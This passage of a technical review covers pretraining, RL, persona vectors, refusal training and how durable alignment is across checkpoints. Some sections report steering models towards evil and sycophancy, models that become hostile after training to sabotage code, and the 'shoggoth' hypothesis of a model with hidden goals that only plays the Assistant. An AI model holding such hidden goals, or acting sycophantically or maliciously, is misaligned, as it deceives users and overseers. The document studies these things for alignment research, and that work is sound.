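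In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) examined the dispute using models whose entire training data they controlled. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic story problems that required 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right.

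On problems of the length seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when it used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally and which Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not extend the model's abilities in the same way.

This accounts for much of the disagreement. Studies that found only sharpening mostly used maths and coding tests that pretraining had already covered well. At 4 billion tokens, by contrast, the model solves only a few GSM8K problems, which leaves RL room to improve it. SFT on the same questions uses up some of that room before RL begins, which would explain why order mattered. The synthetic models are tiny, though, and real pretraining text has no such clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar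 problems.

### How strong the base model has to be

Theoretical work describes the requirement in terms of coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the ideal tuned model, π*, and under the base model:

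$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the tuned model should give some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, the coefficient C_cov is at least 500,000. In this setting, any algorithm needs at least on the order of min(C_cov, e^(R/β)) samples, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. The bound includes the second term because a strong penalty keeps the ideal tuned model close to the base.

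Even when coverage is poor, an algorithm that explores deliberately can learn from relatively few graded answers, but it still has to do the computation needed to find answers worth grading. The proof concerns the worst case in a simplified model, similar to a network in which only the last layer can change. In practice, learning to solve easy problems may make harder ones reachable.

Pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often the model gives a good answer at least N times less probability than the data distribution π does:

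$$\text{Cov}_N=P_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here π̂ is the trained model, and a lower value is better. They prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best, to succeed. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the model's overall fit to the data improved. For large N, coverage also predicted pass@N better than overall fit did.

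In principle, a later checkpoint could therefore have a lower loss and still be a worse starting point for RL. But the proof is about best-of-N. Chen and colleagues say coverage is probably necessary for GRPO too, but acknowledge that this is less well understood.

This is all consistent with success at 4 billion tokens. A 2% success rate, or about one correct answer in 50, is easily enough coverage for groups of 32. In these arguments, a "strong base" is a model that sometimes succeeds at the particular task, and a short pretraining run on well-chosen text can produce one. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, RL failed to transfer reasoning to a new story setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded when it made up 1% or more.

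A checkpoint that can benefit from RL may still be a poor place to stop pretraining. In their chess models, Shen and colleagues found that lower pretraining loss predicted a higher reward for the same amount of RL, and that with more pretraining data, the reward rose faster as they added RL compute. Pass@k depended more on pretraining than pass@1 did. As the total budget grew, it was best to give a larger share to RL and keep the pretraining token count near the usual compute-optimal amount. Similarly, *EvoLM* found that RL results improved little once pretraining went far beyond that amount.

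### The same recipe before and after mid-training

Mid-training changes coverage quickly because it concentrates on selected text. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens of web text, maths, code and science. They also applied RL directly to four of the base models, using the same mix of problems.

The mid-trained models finished RL far ahead of the base models. On AIME, a hard maths competition, three of the four base models stayed near zero throughout RL. The fourth, Nemotron-H, made moderate progress, perhaps because its pretraining had included more useful maths. Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, scored about 37 points lower in maths, 14 in code and 5 in science when RL started from the base model rather than the mid-trained one.

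Most of the maths gap existed before RL began. Granite's maths average rose from 9 to 49 during mid-training. Working back from the final scores suggests that RL added roughly 5 points to the base model's maths average and 3 to the mid-trained model's. It added more than 20 points to both models' science scores. Mid-training clearly increased the gain from RL only in code. Equal gains are not equally hard to achieve from such different starting scores, but the result favours the mid-trained model less than the final scores suggest.

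The choice of RL problems also favoured mid-training. The team selected maths problems that mid-trained Granite had solved exactly once in 16 attempts, so they were hard but solvable for that model. Most were probably far too hard for the base models, so few groups of sampled answers would have contained a correct one. Matching the problems to each checkpoint's ability would test its potential more fairly, but the recipe would then differ between checkpoints.

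*PRISM* offers better evidence for an effect on RL gains in its comparison of two mid-training mixes, one with science data and one without. The table shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, before and after RL on maths and code alone:

| Model | Without science, before RL | Without science, after RL | With science, before RL | With science, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
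| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 19.5 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 19.0 | 35.5 | 29.1 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 | 40.9 |

In LLaMA, the science data made a difference of 1.5 points before RL and 11 points after. The RL problems contained no science, so RL must have helped the model make better use of something it had learned in mid-training. SFT similarly revealed hidden gains in OLMo-1B. Part of the change may be that the models got better at answering multiple-choice questions, since both LLaMA versions scored lower before RL than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

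Runwal and colleagues also report that RL makes identical weight changes whether or not mid-training came first. Their measurements support a weaker claim. In Granite, the changes had almost the same relative size (0.0004 from the base and 0.0003 after mid-training) and fell on similar parts of the network, but the team did not compare their directions. Two runs with the same optimiser settings can easily move the weights equally far while learning different things. For example, the two mid-training mixes moved Granite's weights almost equally far but in substantially different directions (cosine similarity 0.52).

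The team also tracked coding problems that mid-trained Granite had failed in all 16 attempts, and the model gradually learned to solve some of them during RL. This suggests that RL widened the range of problems it could solve, but it could probably already solve some of them occasionally. A model with a 2% success rate on a problem would fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time.

A larger study of coding agents found clear benefits after SFT but little evidence about RL. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, mid-trained two NVIDIA models mostly on software-engineering data, with a small share of recorded agent sessions. They gave the models the same SFT before and after this stage. The smaller model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and its mid-training learning rate was constant after a short warm-up:

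| Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 |
| 100B | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 |
| 300B | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 |
| 500B | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 |

All three tests measure whether the model can fix problems in real software. Most of the gain on Verified and Pro came in the first 100 billion tokens, while Multilingual kept improving. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and full SFT, the 120-billion-parameter model gained 4 points on DeepSWE, a harder test with long tasks, but lost 1.1 on Multilingual and 2.1 on Pro. The team ran each comparison once and did not test whether the same number of tokens used for ordinary pretraining or longer SFT would have helped as much.

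The team ran RL on the smaller model after SFT, for only 20 GRPO steps and with one seed. Unlike in *PRISM*, they kept only problems that both versions solved some of the time, so both had a training signal from the start. Neither version improved on SWE-bench Verified. The one without mid-training went from 61.2 to 60.4 and the mid-trained one from 63.2 to 63.0, which kept its lead at about two points. Singhal and colleagues say the run was too short to show whether mid-training increases the gain from RL.

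## When the traits that post-training adjusts first appear

Reinforcement learning works only on a checkpoint that can already solve some of the training problems. Training a model to be polite or harmless may similarly depend on whether pretraining has produced some internal representation of those traits. One team searched successive checkpoints for such representations and found several surprisingly early in pretraining. Almost nobody has tested whether safety training would also work that early.

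### Finding a trait in a model's activations

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for persona vectors, which are directions in the model's residual stream that correspond to traits. The residual stream is a list of several thousand numbers to which each layer adds its output. The four traits studied were evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people), sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

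The usual way to find such a direction is to tell a chat model to behave maliciously, for example, and record its activations. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the team gave it text to continue instead. Each prompt describes a man called Alex, either as malicious or as kind, and then begins a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The extraction has four steps:

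1. The checkpoint continues prompts that combine 20 situations with five pairs of opposite descriptions.
2. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The team keeps only coherent continuations that show the intended character.
3. For each kept continuation, the team averages the activations at one layer over all the generated tokens.
4. The team averages these results separately for the two kinds of character and subtracts one from the other.

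The persona vector is therefore

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

where h̄⁺ is the average for the malicious Alex and h̄⁻ the average for the kind one. To steer a model, the team adds this vector to the activation h at the same layer while the model writes:

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here μ is the typical length of an activation in the steered model, and c sets the steering strength, so at c = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Scaling by μ makes checkpoints comparable, because activation lengths change greatly during pretraining. The steering effect is the rise in the judge's trait score on 20 new, neutral situations, with ten continuations of each.

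### From 13 billion tokens to the end of the run

The team tested 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. Vectors became usable within the first 0.22% of pretraining, which appears to mean the checkpoint at about 13 billion tokens. The percentage is small partly because the run is so long, but 13 billion tokens is also early for a model of this size. It is less than 2 tokens per parameter, under a tenth of the compute-optimal ratio.

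According to the paper, the evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, which is probably the same checkpoint as the one at 13 billion tokens where extraction first worked. If so, the trait was already at full strength by then, and the experiment missed its growth. Extraction requires fluent text that clearly shows the trait, which the earliest checkpoints could not produce. They may still have had a weaker or less accessible version of the same representation, so 13 billion tokens is the latest plausible point at which it first appeared.

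By 21 billion tokens, steering could turn a sentence about business competitors into a story in which Alex decides to kill them. Vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness also worked by then. The share of continuations that passed the judge's filter generally rose during pretraining, but the steering effect did not follow it closely. Some vectors from checkpoints that rarely produced a convincing character worked as well as those from later checkpoints.

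Humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that it requires a subtler command of language than malice does, which is plausible. But they steered humour at a different layer and at a strength of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the other three traits. They chose these settings to keep the text coherent, so the comparison between traits is unequal. If a model becomes incoherent sooner when steered towards humour, it will look less humorous regardless of how well it represents humour.

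The average effects were also modest. In the final base model, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. The standard deviation was about 27 points, so many continuations probably changed little while a few became very malicious. The steered continuations had an average coherence score of 59.

### Early directions in a finished model

The directions changed considerably after they first appeared. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the early and late vectors are related, but only weakly. Part of the difference may be noise, since an early vector can be an average over only a few usable continuations.

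Even so, the early vectors still steered the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model, which had gone through SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. The geometry helps explain why the early vectors still worked, since pushing an activation along the early direction also moves it 30% as far along the final one. More than one direction also seems to work. When the team extracted evil vectors from dialogues and stories as well as descriptions, the cosines between the three types were all below 0.5, yet each type could steer the model on the others' test prompts.

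Unlike the checkpoint comparisons in earlier sections, this experiment never post-trains the checkpoints. It takes vectors from many checkpoints and applies them to one post-trained Instruct model, which has the language skills of the full pretraining run even when the vector comes from an early checkpoint. The result therefore shows that a usable representation exists early, which is only one part of alignability. It does not show that a checkpoint at 13 billion tokens would respond to alignment training, or that the effects would last. The team also only steered models towards the four traits, so it did not test whether the same directions could make an early checkpoint better behaved.

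To check that the effect was specific to the traits, the team steered five of the base checkpoints with two kinds of control vector of the same length. One was a random direction, and the other was computed from the real activations after shuffling the labels that marked them as showing the trait or its opposite. Both had average effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. So a large disturbance alone does not make a model sound evil. The evil vector could still represent menacing prose in general rather than a malicious character, because shuffling the labels removes differences in tone and subject as well as character. Evil and impolite vectors also moved in parallel during pretraining, so the two may share a component of general hostility.

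The team repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. Every trait had a usable vector at some point, and humour was easier to steer than in Olmo 3. But the first available checkpoint came at 210 billion tokens, about 26 per parameter, so the replication could not test whether the vectors appear as early as in Olmo 3. Early impolite and sycophantic vectors mostly still worked on the finished Apertus Instruct model, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of the 15-trillion-token run had almost no effect on it. So for evil, the trait that matters most to safety, only Olmo 3 supports the finding that early directions survive post-training.

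### What each post-training stage changes

The team also applied the same base-model vectors to the Olmo 3 models released after each stage of post-training. SFT reduced only the effect of the impolite vectors, perhaps because the example answers were polite. Preference optimisation (DPO) reduced the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

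SFT even seemed to increase the effect of the evil vectors. The change of prompt may be responsible, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the post-trained models in chat format. They attribute the increase to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but that cannot explain this result, because every vector in this test came from a base checkpoint.

The models' ordinary behaviour followed a different pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the same family of Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers without any steering:

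| Model | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |

SFT produced nearly all of the safety improvement here, and DPO made the models slightly less safe. This can be consistent with the finding that "suppression is concentrated at DPO" if SFT changes what the model does by default and DPO makes that default harder to overturn by steering. In that case, the finding describes how the model responds to steering, and developers can't use it to judge when the model becomes safe to use.

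### The persona selection model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues take their results as support for the persona selection model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe this idea on Anthropic's alignment blog and credit it to many earlier writers. It makes two claims:

- Pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of who they are.
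- Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users of the finished product mostly interact with that character.

On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains. This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code also become hostile in unrelated conversations. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious in other ways. The broader hostility does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing such code is then just following instructions.

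Other evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters and also exists in base models. The paper concludes that post-training moves models towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". The Olmo 3 results show that some trait directions exist almost from the start of pretraining.

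Early trait directions are what the first claim predicts, but they are much weaker evidence for the second. Marks and colleagues describe several rival accounts of what controls a finished assistant, and all of them can accept that pretraining teaches a model about characters:

- **The operating system.** The language model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the Assistant.
- **The shoggoth.** The language model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. The name comes from a fictional monster often drawn wearing a friendly mask.
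- **The router.** Post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between characters, and this mechanism may in effect pursue a goal, such as keeping users engaged.
- **The actor or narrative.** Another character plays the Assistant, or the model continues a story in which the Assistant eventually turns bad.

Finding a persona vector at 13 billion tokens does not show which of these accounts is right, since a shoggoth would also need to represent characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. They warn that researchers may find representations inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates, which would bias the evidence towards the inherited ones.

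### How much post-training adds

Sycophancy is a useful test of how far "selection" describes post-training, because researchers have followed both the representation and the behaviour. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They showed each model a short moral dilemma and a verdict written as if the model had already given it. A user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and they measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

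In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this difference was 0.24 at the end of the main pretraining stage. It rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. In Apertus, it stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. Both models had usable sycophancy vectors trillions of tokens before these increases. A model can therefore represent a trait long before the trait shows much in conversation. The type of training data also seems to matter more than the number of tokens.

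Huang and Cai also examined which dilemmas each model gave way on under pressure. They scored how well an earlier checkpoint predicted this pattern in the finished model, beyond what its answers without pressure already showed. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement. Across six finished models, the model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98 for stated disagreement, while the base model scored at most 0.15. The general tendency to give way usually predates post-training, but the particular dilemmas on which a model gives way are mostly determined during it, so "selecting a character" seems to understate what post-training does.

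Post-training may also alter the representations themselves. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that a small set of directions for moral content settled during pretraining, but that post-training then rotated them by about 40 degrees. In Olmo 3, refusal depended only on the part of this content concerning harm. A checkpoint could therefore represent morality in rich detail and still lack the link between harm and refusal.

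Studies disagree about whether that link exists before post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested an OLMo base model on 60 harmful prompts and found little refusal and no direction that controlled it. It did find such a direction after SFT. But *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral refused 48%, 35% and 16% of harmful queries. Removing a small set of neurons from each model almost eliminated these refusals, while removing random neurons had much less effect.

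The second study is good evidence that some finished base models can already refuse. It is weaker evidence for a ready-made refusal mechanism, because the team found the neurons by optimising which ones to keep so that the remaining network would refuse, which is itself a kind of training. Separate searches of the same model also produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%. These base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data. If so, the point at which refusal first appears would depend on when and where the data was collected. Neither study looked at earlier pretraining checkpoints.

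### The same safety training at different checkpoints

A direct test would be to give a series of checkpoints from one pretraining run the same training in safety, refusal or honesty, then measure their behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a study designed to do this. There seems to be no usable comparison for honesty. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) includes one for refusal, but only as a by-product of studying something else.

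One experiment tested whether the last text a model sees in pretraining affects its later alignment. It took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from several points in pretraining and trained copies on another 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. Every copy then received the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some that taught refusal, followed by DPO on general preference data. The table gives the average share of harmful requests refused on three tests, over three training runs. Most of the figures after DPO are calculated from the reported losses, and a few test questions differ between rows.

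| Pretraining before the extra text | Extra text | Refusal after SFT | Refusal after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49B tokens | None | 88% | about 50% |
| 49B tokens | Web pages | 90% | about 57% |
| 49B tokens | Safety discussions | 88% | about 64% |
| 4T tokens | Web pages | – | 85% |
| 4T tokens | Safety discussions | – | 84% |

After 49 billion tokens of pretraining, SFT alone made the model refuse nearly nine in ten harmful requests. The copies trained on web pages give the fairest comparison between checkpoints because they differ only in their earlier pretraining. After the full recipe, the copy from the later checkpoint refused 28 percentage points more often, a gap far larger than the variation between training runs. Refusal training can therefore work after about 1% of the pretraining run, but its effect was much weaker by the end of post-training. Without the later checkpoint's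 refusal rate after SFT, it is unclear how much of its advantage came from a higher rate at that stage and how much from a smaller drop afterwards.

Refusing is also easier than recognising harm. After SFT, the 49-billion-token copies scored about 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four options. A model that knows so little may have learned to refuse anything that sounds alarming. In a repeat with Pythia at 50 billion tokens, the copy trained on web pages refused 59% of harmful requests after DPO, but also 38% of a set of safe or borderline ones. A fair comparison across checkpoints would report both rates at each one and start much earlier. For a model of this size, 49 billion tokens is more than twice the compute-optimal amount, whereas persona vectors appeared at less than a tenth of the compute-optimal amount.

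Safety text protected refusal only if it came last, and its benefit shrank from 9 points at 49 billion tokens to 3 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, because 500 million tokens is a smaller share of a longer run. A control supports this explanation, since cutting the safety text to 5 million tokens at the 49-billion-token checkpoint almost eliminated its benefit. But there was also less loss of refusal to prevent at 4 trillion tokens, which could account for some of the decline. At that checkpoint, the copy trained on web pages still refused 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it can have lost at most about 15 points, compared with about 32 at 49 billion tokens.

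Two other studies varied when safety material entered pretraining and gave every finished model the same post-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began adding it at one of three points in a 600-billion-token run: at the start, after 20% or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% often produced the safest models. With a decoding method that avoids text the model flags as harmful, adding it from the start worked best. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing.

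Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by giving 3-billion-parameter models the same reflections on values either throughout pretraining or only in its final stage. The models that received them throughout followed the intended values more closely and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The models that received them only in the final stage resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) at least as well. If the same pattern holds for post-training, a study that tested only whether checkpoints refuse harmful requests could find that timing hardly matters and miss a large effect on the model's values.

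## Whether longer pretraining makes alignment less durable

Alignability also includes how well the intended behaviour survives later fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this behaviour reverses more quickly when pretraining has been longer. They trained several checkpoints on the same alignment data, then on the same contrary data, and tracked how fast the behaviour reversed. The study was not designed to show how well each checkpoint responds to safety training.

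### Elasticity

Ji and colleagues use "elasticity" to mean the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour when trained further. It has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound is an aligned model's quick return to that distribution when later training works against the alignment, and it is faster the further alignment had moved the model. Formally, a model is elastic if a simple procedure and a dataset much smaller than the alignment set can bring it back to within a fixed distance of where it started. The behaviour need not concern safety, and half of the main experiments use the tone of film reviews.

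To test resistance, the team ran SFT on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, saved each model after every third of the data, and collected the saved models' answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096.

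This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two directions used different answers. If SFT made a model's answers more varied, the later answers would be harder for any model to predict, whether or not it is elastic. The test also used only finished base models, so it can't show whether resistance grows during pretraining.

### The compression argument

A language model can serve as a compressor. A token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Lower next-token loss therefore means a shorter file. Ji and colleagues treat pretraining and alignment as the compression of one pooled dataset, in which the probability of a text is an average weighted by the size of each part:

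$$p=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ whatever the model learns afterwards. Write k for |D₁|/|D₂| and l for |D₃|/|D₂|. The theorem concerns what happens to the normalised compression rates γ₁ and γ₂ of the first two datasets as D₃ grows:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, k is 1,000, so compression of the alignment data should change roughly a thousand times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size as the stiffness. The same force acts on both springs, but the weaker one stretches more.

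The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The vocabulary has only two tokens. The model learns the exact probabilities of texts up to some length, which is greater for larger models, and compresses these shortened texts optimally.
- The three datasets are independent. In each, the probabilities of texts follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are common and most are rare.
- k is very large and l is very small.
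- The model learns from all three datasets as one pool, so their order makes no difference.

Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation, but I think pooling the pretraining and fine-tuning data is the bigger problem. Fine-tuning comes last, and recent data influences a model far more than its share of the tokens would suggest. If a billion tokens of instructions counted for only a thousandth of a model's behaviour, SFT would hardly work. The theorem also doesn't include the learning rate or the model's weights.

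It also does not predict that alignment becomes less durable as pretraining gets longer. In the paper's proof, dγ₂/dl shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k and dγ₁/dl in proportion to 1/k². Ten times as much pretraining would make the ratio between them ten times larger, but the same later training would affect the alignment data only a tenth as much.

The proof also contains a mistake. One step replaces the pooled probability with the contribution from pretraining alone, which drops a term as large as the final result. With that term restored, the ratio is still about k, but the two rates have opposite signs. Adding unrelated data makes compression slightly worse for the pretraining data, because the pool is already close to ideal for it and almost any addition hurts. It makes compression slightly better for the alignment data, because the pool fits that data poorly and a little dilution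 helps. The evidence for elasticity therefore has to come from the experiments.

### The same contrary data at successive checkpoints

The rebound experiments begin with SFT on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of the desired behaviour. A second round of SFT uses 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. For film reviews, the model continues the first few words of an IMDb review, and a classifier measures how often the result is positive. For safety, the examples are safe and unsafe replies from the BeaverTails dataset, and another model scores how harmful the trained model's answers are.

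In Llama 2 7B and the smaller Gemma 2B, the models with the most positive training started highest and fell fastest, then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall as rebound and the levelling off as resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained behaviour again. They repeated the experiment in several versions:

| What varied | Task | Contrary training |
|---|---|---|
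| TinyLlama at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens | Reviews and safety | SFT |
| An unnamed model at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens | Reviews | SFT |
| Checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens | Reviews | DPO, with the negative review as the preferred answer |
| Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Reviews and safety | SFT |
| The same three sizes, in reversed order | Reviews | Negative examples first, then positive ones |

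In the first three rows, later checkpoints fell faster at the start and more slowly afterwards. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same way, including when the order was reversed. The reversed version shows that the effect isn't specific to losing good behaviour, but it compares only model sizes, so it can't show whether longer pretraining also speeds up the loss of bad behaviour.

The size of the checkpoint effect is unclear. The paper shows it only in graphs, where the shaded bands show the spread across different amounts of positive data, not across repeated runs. The paper also doesn't report fine-tuning learning rates, which could easily determine how fast a checkpoint loses its alignment.

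A simpler explanation is that later checkpoints learn everything faster. Suppose that after the first round a late checkpoint writes positive reviews 95% of the time and an early one 85%, and that the same contrary data then brings both down to 20%. The late checkpoint has fallen further, but both may have simply learned to write negative reviews rather than reverted to their pretrained behaviour. Contrary data can't separate these explanations, because it teaches the same behaviour that counts as reversion. Unrelated data could, because a model that drifts back to its pretrained tone while learning chemistry, for example, hasn't been taught that tone by the new data.

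### Rebound without a large corpus

Another account of rebound does without the size of the corpus. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how one step of SFT changes p, the chance that a model gives an aligned answer. They split the change into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

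$$R=-\,p\,N_{+}+(1-p)\,N_{-}$$

N₊ measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of each next token, so it equals 1 if every aligned answer continues with the same token and 0.25 if four tokens are equally likely. N₋ is the same quantity for the other answers. If both are 0.25, R is −0.2 at p = 0.9 and +0.2 at p = 0.1, so the force pushes p down in an aligned model and up in a misaligned one. If all the aligned answers use one stock phrase and N₋ stays at 0.25, N₊ is 1 and the force at p = 0.9 becomes −0.875. The change in p is also multiplied by p(1 − p), so it is small when the model is almost certain to answer one way.

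The experiments used base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, first tuned lightly on general instructions. Contrary training quickly returned safety scores to their starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave recovered just as readily when trained on harmless data. Among models with matched safety scores, those that had learned to refuse with a fixed template lost their safety faster than those that had seen varied refusals.

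That last result also held when the later data was Alpaca, a set of general instructions unrelated to safety. This is better evidence of real reversion than results from contrary data, and it suggests more varied safety examples as a practical remedy. But Huang and colleagues did not compare checkpoints, so longer pretraining might also matter.

The team also retrained some models on the original data after their scores had returned to their starting values. Those that had received more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster. A model can therefore behave as it did before alignment without returning to the same internal state.

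### Hard to override and easy to damage

Elasticity, the idea that long pretraining makes a model's original behaviour hard to override, seems to conflict with the finding that later checkpoints forget pretrained abilities more easily.

Springer and colleagues measured how much general ability a fine-tune destroyed, whereas Ji and colleagues measured how fast a second fine-tune undid the first. Both losses can happen in one model. If a late checkpoint is trained for safety and then trained in the opposite direction, it might end up as rude as its base model and worse at school science questions.

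Progressive sensitivity could even produce both results. If a late checkpoint's outputs change more for the same change in its weights, it should pick up alignment faster, lose it faster and forget more unrelated material on the way. The compression formulas, taken as published, predict something else:

| As pretraining gets longer | Compression formulas | Progressive sensitivity | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
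| Damage to pretrained abilities from the same fine-tuning | Shrinks | Grows | Grew in small models |
| Loss of alignment under the same contrary training | Shrinks | Grows | Initial loss was faster in later checkpoints |

So the conflict is between the theorem and the measurements. The theory ignores the order of training, so it is a poor reason to doubt what Springer and colleagues measured. We don't yet know whether sensitivity explains the TinyLlama result, because nobody has measured how much a fixed weight change damages those checkpoints.

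Learning-rate decay could confound both findings. Ji and colleagues don't discuss TinyLlama's schedule. If TinyLlama used a standard cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak, the learning rate would have been about 33% of its peak at 2 trillion tokens, 16% at 2.5 trillion and 10% at 3 trillion. A faster reversal at 3 trillion could come from the lower learning rate instead of the extra text.

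Learning-rate decay is less of a problem for the earlier checkpoints. On the same schedule, the learning rate would have fallen only from almost 100% to 78% of its peak between 0.1 and 1.0 trillion tokens, so decay could explain little of any difference between them. This favours token count as the explanation, if the unnamed model was TinyLlama or had a similar schedule. But a model also improves a great deal over that stretch, so faster learning becomes more plausible too.

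The best evidence against the claim that longer pretraining makes alignment less durable is the OLMo 2 refusal experiment by Lu and colleagues. General preference training reduced refusal less than half as much in the 4-trillion-token checkpoint as in the 49-billion-token one. This result may differ from the others because the preference data did not contradict the earlier refusal training. Customers' fine-tuning data usually doesn't contradict a model's alignment training either.

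A better test would start with checkpoints from a stretch of pretraining at a constant learning rate, such as the long middle stage of SmolLM3. The researcher would align each checkpoint to the same score, then train some copies on data that contradicts the alignment training and others on unrelated data, at several learning rates. If later checkpoints still lost more alignment after training on the unrelated data, that would show that longer pretraining makes alignment less durable.

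### Putting alignment data into pretraining

Several teams have tested whether alignment lasts longer if it begins during pretraining. Their experiments change the pretraining data and keep the length of pretraining roughly fixed, whereas a checkpoint comparison varies the length. Early safety data could therefore make alignment more durable even if longer pretraining makes it less durable.

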